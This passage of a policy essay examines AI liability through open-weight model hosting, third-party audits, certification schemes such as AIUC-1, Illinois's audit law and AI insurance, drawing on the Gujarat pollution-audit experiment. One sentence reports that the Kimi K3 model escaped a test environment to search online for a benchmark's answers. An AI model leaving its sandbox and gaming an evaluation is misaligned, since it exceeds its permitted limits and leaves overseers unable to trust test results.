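Moonshot was also under pressure from governments. In July, British and American government institutes jointly tested K3's hacking ability (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They found it the strongest open-weight model for cyber operations, with no safeguards against offensive use, according to Park's *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (2026). It was still far behind the leading models in a British test (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). Also in July, the White House accused Moonshot of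 using banned Nvidia chips. In August, K3 drew more scrutiny when it escaped from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. Baptista's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) connects the announcement with wider fears about AI-powered hacking.

We can only guess whether this pressure influenced Moonshot. It may have hoped to avoid restrictions on its models, prepare for future rules or reassure business customers. It chose to address hacking, a danger that two governments had just tested, but hacking was also an obvious choice because the extra training had nearly tripled the model's score. We would learn more from seeing whether Moonshot makes similar cuts for dangers that governments haven't tested.

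Reputation is a weaker motive if outsiders can't see what a developer has done. Anyone with enough computing power can test the released model, but Moonshot has not released the version that scored 90.5%. Outsiders can therefore find out how dangerous the model is, but not how much the precaution reduced the danger. A government institute could solve this by testing both versions before release.

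### Companies that host open-weight models

Most deployers can't easily run a model as large as K3. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a 2026 newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes and are usable mainly by organisations with a lot of computing equipment. Other deployers can rent the model from a hosting company, which gives them a contract with the host but not necessarily with the developer. For example, NVIDIA (2026) applies its own terms to a trial service for Kimi K2.6 and also lists Moonshot's licence.

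A host can run filters, keep logs and suspend customers, just as the developer of a closed model can. It may have little reason to do so when several hosts offer the same model at the same price. If its filter sometimes blocks harmless requests, customers can move to a host without one. Requiring every host to run a filter would remove that disadvantage, and a regulator could check a few dozen hosts more easily than thousands of deployers. The rule wouldn't cover anyone who runs the model on their own computers. Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of hosts to future research.

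### What deployers gain from openness

A deployer of an open-weight model can run as many tests as it can afford, examine the model's internal workings, and keep using the exact version it tested, which protects it from faulty updates. Its test results are also useful to other deployers of the same model. If 50 deployers each spent $10,000 testing the same weights and published their results, each would benefit from $500,000 worth of tests, but each would also be tempted to wait for the others to pay.

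Openness also gives deployers more choice. Xu and colleagues report that in July 2026 a coalition of developers, cloud companies and open-source groups argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid depending on one supplier. A deployer that dislikes its host's prices or safeguards can move the same model to another host without adapting a new one.

Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to reconstruct how an agent running on OpenAI models had broken into its systems. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argues in its newsletter that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". Restrictions on open models would hinder defenders, though one investigation doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers.

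Deployers need to know things that the weights don't readily reveal, such as what data the developer used and which tests it ran. They may also have less right to ask. Qiu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the developer makes money from them. A bank with its own AI team could learn a good deal by testing the model itself, but a small travel agency would probably have to rely on tests published by others, which might not cover questions about refunds.

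## Audits, certification and insurance

A deployer that can't test a model itself, such as a travel agency, could rely on an outside check. An auditor could review the developer's safety work, every customer could see the result in a certificate, and an insurer could charge less to firms that use a certified model.

### How an outsider could help

In the first example of a hidden precaution, a filter cost the developer 2 and cut the deployer's expected loss from 10 to 5, but the deployer wouldn't pay for a filter it couldn't see. If an auditor charges 1 to confirm the filter is there, the deployer can safely buy it, and the two firms share a gain of 2. A certificate lets one audit serve many customers. Split among 100 deployers, an audit that cost 50 would add only 0.5 to each one's bill.

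The auditor must be able to measure a precaution, such as a filter, and have a reason to report it truthfully. The precaution must also stay in place after the auditor leaves, which PCI DSS assessments in the card industry did not reliably ensure.

An insurer can give a firm a reason to take care even if the firm could never pay for the harm. The start-up with assets of 20 would not spend 2 on a filter that saved it only 1. But if it had to buy full insurance, at a premium of 10 without the filter and 5 with it, the filter would save it 5 and it would install the filter. A law or a large customer would have to require the insurance, because the start-up's own expected loss without the filter is only 2 and it would not buy the cover voluntarily.

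Insurers must be able to tell careful firms from careless ones. The policy memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* warns that insurers who lack good data may put a cautious AI company and a reckless one in the same price band, so that the cautious company subsidises the reckless one.

Insurers also need to avoid losses that all happen at once. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 10% chance of losing 100 in a year. If their accidents are independent, the insurer pays out about 10,000 a year and rarely more than 12,000. If they all use one model and the only danger is a faulty update that affects them all, the insurer has a 90% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 10% chance of paying 100,000. The memo compares this to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one bad software update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices.

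Liability insurance covers only what a firm legally owes. If the hotel has no legal claim over an invented cancellation policy, the agency's insurer has no reason to care about it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required the factories that could pollute the most to submit a yearly environmental audit. For the factories studied here, a private firm does the audit. It must visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

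The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories and made four changes there for two years:

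- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the colleges' most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

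The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated some readings there too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

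The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from picking more honest firms. But the improvement was incomplete, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

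Factories under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the comparison group's. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group made the difference look larger. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

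The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions in pollution. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for those factories. Truthful audits therefore reduced pollution where a bad report was likely to lead to a severe penalty, and might have achieved little under a regulator that ignored the audits.

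The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but all the factories under the new system got it at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts work best together. Rechecks alone would be weak if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency.

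### The melon farm that scored 96%

An honest auditor can also fail by asking the wrong questions. In July 2011 a private auditor inspected the packing house of Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, and gave it 96 points out of 100 and a "superior" rating. Melons packed there that summer caused a listeria outbreak that made 147 people ill and killed 33 of them.

The farm had hired an auditing company, which sent a subcontractor. The subcontractor noted that the water used to wash the melons contained no disinfectant, but the scoring system took off no points for this. Federal inspectors who visited after the outbreak found listeria on the equipment, water pooling on the floor, and machinery that was hard to clean.

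Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who reported false numbers, this auditor recorded an important fact, but it didn't affect the score. Randomly assigning auditors and rechecking their work might therefore have produced the same 96 points. A customer who sees only the score can miss something that the auditor wrote down. A single disaster can't show how often food audits fail, since nobody investigates the farms that pass and then harm no one.

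### Two certificates for AI companies

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it, how staff assess risks and what they do when something goes wrong. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the ISO standard applies to the management system, not to an AI agent's behaviour. Two companies could both hold the certificate even if one's chatbot invented refund policies ten times as often as the other's.

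Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's accreditation board, lists the requirements for certifiers under a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006. According to Sensiba, an American audit firm, the US accreditation body ANAB approved its first ISO 42001 certifier in September 2024. This oversight may discourage careless audits, but the company that wants the certificate still chooses and pays the certifier.

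AIUC-1, launched in 2025, comes closer to testing the product a deployer buys. The start-up behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), wrote more than 50 requirements for AI agents on areas such as security, reliability and privacy. An outside auditor examines documents and other evidence, while AIUC tests the agent and retests it every quarter. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the process includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other difficult situations.

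The company seeking certification decides which agent to submit and which tools and data to include. If a travel agency later connects a certified agent to its refund system, that combination may be untested. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions, tools and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

Zeltser also questions AIUC's incentives. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that goes with them. The company under review picks its auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

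*AIUC-1 Explained*, from Mindgard, summarises the AIUC founders' reply that they have money at stake too, because losses on insured agents would reduce the commission AIUC earns. That gives AIUC a real reason to be strict, and the rating agencies had no close equivalent. But AIUC earns commission while other insurers pay the claims, so it has less to lose than they do. It also gains from each new certificate straight away, while a serious claim might take years to arrive.

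The market is still small enough that some participants have more than one role. Fortune (2025) lists a co-founder of Anthropic among AIUC's investors. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* describes a company that has had its own AI agents certified and also sells software that supports AIUC-1 audits. Both arrangements are good reasons for someone independent to repeat a sample of the tests, though neither proves that anyone has been lenient.

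### Illinois and the White House accord

The certificates are voluntary, but Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The act forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see all the documents it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read them on site and take no copies.

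These rules address only part of the problem found in Gujarat. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract. The rules also don't require anyone to repeat any of the auditor's work.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own published plan for catastrophic risks. A developer with a vague plan will pass more easily than one that promised a precise test before every release. The law doesn't require the auditor to test the model, although the plan must describe how the developer uses outside experts to assess risks. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Like the reports that California requires, audit reports will cover only extreme dangers, not ordinary failures such as a model inventing a refund policy.

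NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group that opposed the bill, told legislators that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits, although a developer could be fined up to $3 million. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to develop them, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. The delay helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the new methods will measure anything useful. Malackowski (2026), in an opinion article on the law, argues that auditors need measurable criteria, records that another professional can reproduce and results that are comparable between companies.

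Developers also have a reason to keep audits vague. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns them that an audit report may become evidence in a lawsuit or a guide for regulators, and advises them to consider which parts legal privilege might protect, as it has protected Workday's bias tests.

Some developers will have outside auditors before the Illinois requirement begins. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from 4 December 2026, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The commitments Stan lists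 don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Pollution at the factory | Random draw | Central fund |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management procedures | Certified company | Certified company |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and the controls around it | Certified company, though AIUC runs the tests | Certified company |
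| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law and the developer's own safety plan | Developer | Developer |
| White House accord | "Model safety", with few details so far | Developer | Developer |

Illinois could borrow more from Gujarat. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the law, and legislators could add audit fees to that charge and have the state assign auditors at random. With only a few large developers and perhaps fewer qualified auditors, the same pairs would soon meet again, so rechecking audits would matter more than random assignment. Suppose reporting a serious fault would cost an auditor $300,000 in future profit, and being caught in a false report would cost it $2 million in other work. If a second team repeats 20% of the tests, hiding the fault would cost the auditor $400,000 on average, so it would do better to report it.

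Rechecking an AI model is harder than taking a second water sample. The developer would have to keep the exact version that the first auditor tested, and both auditors would need to use the same test questions and settings. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the systems may share blind spots. Two auditors who relied on the same model to grade the answers could agree and both be wrong.

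### When insurers exclude AI

Insurers have started to exclude harm caused by AI from ordinary business insurance, which many firms may have assumed would cover a chatbot's mistakes. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and management liability, which applies to almost any use of AI.

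Suppose a firm's chatbot has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million injury, and a safer model would halve that chance. The firm's ordinary insurer charges the same premium whichever model the firm uses. The firm is either an established agency with $5 million in assets or a start-up with $50,000.

| Firm and insurance | Most it would pay each year for the safer model | What an injured person can collect from the firm and its insurer |
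|---|---|---|
| Either firm, ordinary policy covers AI | $0 | $1 million |
| Established agency, AI excluded | $5,000 | $1 million |
| Start-up, AI excluded | $250 | $50,000 |
| Start-up, AI policy priced by risk | $5,000 | $1 million |

The exclusion gives the established agency a reason to demand more from its developer. It can ask for test results, move to a safer model or seek an indemnity, although developers mostly limit indemnities to copyright claims. If many insurers add exclusions at once, a developer will hear the same demands from many customers and may find it worthwhile to meet them.

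The start-up is judgment-proof, so the exclusion barely affects its choice of model and mostly hurts the injured person. According to the memo on mandatory insurance, claimants in this position will seek compensation from the developer, and the EU's new product liability rules will often help them do so.

A separate AI policy priced by risk would solve both problems. But the start-up would again buy one only if somebody required it, because the premium would be at least $5,000 a year and the start-up's own expected loss is at most $500.

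In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The policy could cover losses from a faulty update, which supply contracts leave the customer to pay for. It also gives the insurer a reason to measure the tool's accuracy before selling the policy.

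The first policy linked to AIUC-1 went to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. According to InsurTech Insights, the policy covers the actions of ElevenLabs' voice agents when customers deploy them. ElevenLabs is therefore arranging insurance for risks that its customers partly control. If claims raise its premium, ElevenLabs has a reason to make the agents safer, but a customer who pays nothing extra after an accident has less reason to supervise them. The insurer could make the customer pay the first part of each loss, or refuse to pay if the customer had switched off a required safeguard.

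### Have cyber insurers reduced losses?

Cyber insurance, which has covered hacking and data breaches since the late 1990s, is the closest precedent for AI insurance. The evidence on whether it makes firms more secure is mixed. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped.

Insurers became stricter after ransomware attacks caused heavy losses in 2020 and 2021. Many refused to cover firms that didn't use precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. American insurers' losses on stand-alone cyber policies then fell from about two thirds of premiums in 2021 to under half in 2022, according to the rating agency Fitch.

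Higher prices could explain much of that fall. If insurers raised premiums by half and paid the same claims, a loss ratio of 66% would drop to 44%. Ransomware payments also declined worldwide in 2022. To isolate the effect of the insurers' requirements, a study would have to compare similar firms that did and did not face them.

Insurers' records can suggest which precautions are worth requiring. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Firms that hardened their systems, for instance by switching off features they didn't need, were more than five times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Firms that used multi-factor authentication, which insurers had pushed hardest, were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer one. Firms that harden their systems are probably careful in other ways too, so these figures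 exaggerate the effect of the precaution alone. Still, the comparison required claims from a large number of firms.

AI insurers don't have that claims history yet. Exclusions will slow its growth, because an insurer that refuses all AI claims learns little about what caused them. Models also change so quickly that claims from 2026 may be little help in assessing the products on sale in 2029.

### Does certification prevent incidents?

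Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certification reduces AI incidents. Comparing the number of news reports about certified and uncertified companies would not answer the question. A large certified company might appear more often because it has more users, and companies that are already careful are more likely to seek a certificate.

Researchers would need to know how many tasks each agent handled, how many went wrong and how much harm resulted, before and after certification. They would also need the same figures for similar uncertified agents. Companies would have to define errors the same way, since one might count every wrong refund and another only those that led to a complaint.

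Small errors would be much easier to study than disasters. If 1% of an agent's conversations contained a wrong promise and certification halved that rate, about 4,700 conversations before certification and 4,700 after would usually be enough to detect the change. A busy chatbot could handle 4,700 conversations in a morning. But this comparison would cover only one agent, which might have improved anyway because its developer released a better model. To learn about certification in general, researchers would need dozens of companies, ideally with a lottery to decide which are certified first. AIUC or a government could offer free certification to a randomly chosen half of a group of applicants and ask the rest to wait a year.

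AIUC's quarterly tests could provide some evidence sooner. AIUC could keep a fixed set of attacks alongside its new ones and publish how often each agent failed the fixed set before certification and a year later. An agent that improved on the fixed set but did no better on new attacks would probably have learned to pass the test. Insurers could then check whether agents with better results also led to fewer claims, which a deployer paying extra for a certified agent would want to know.
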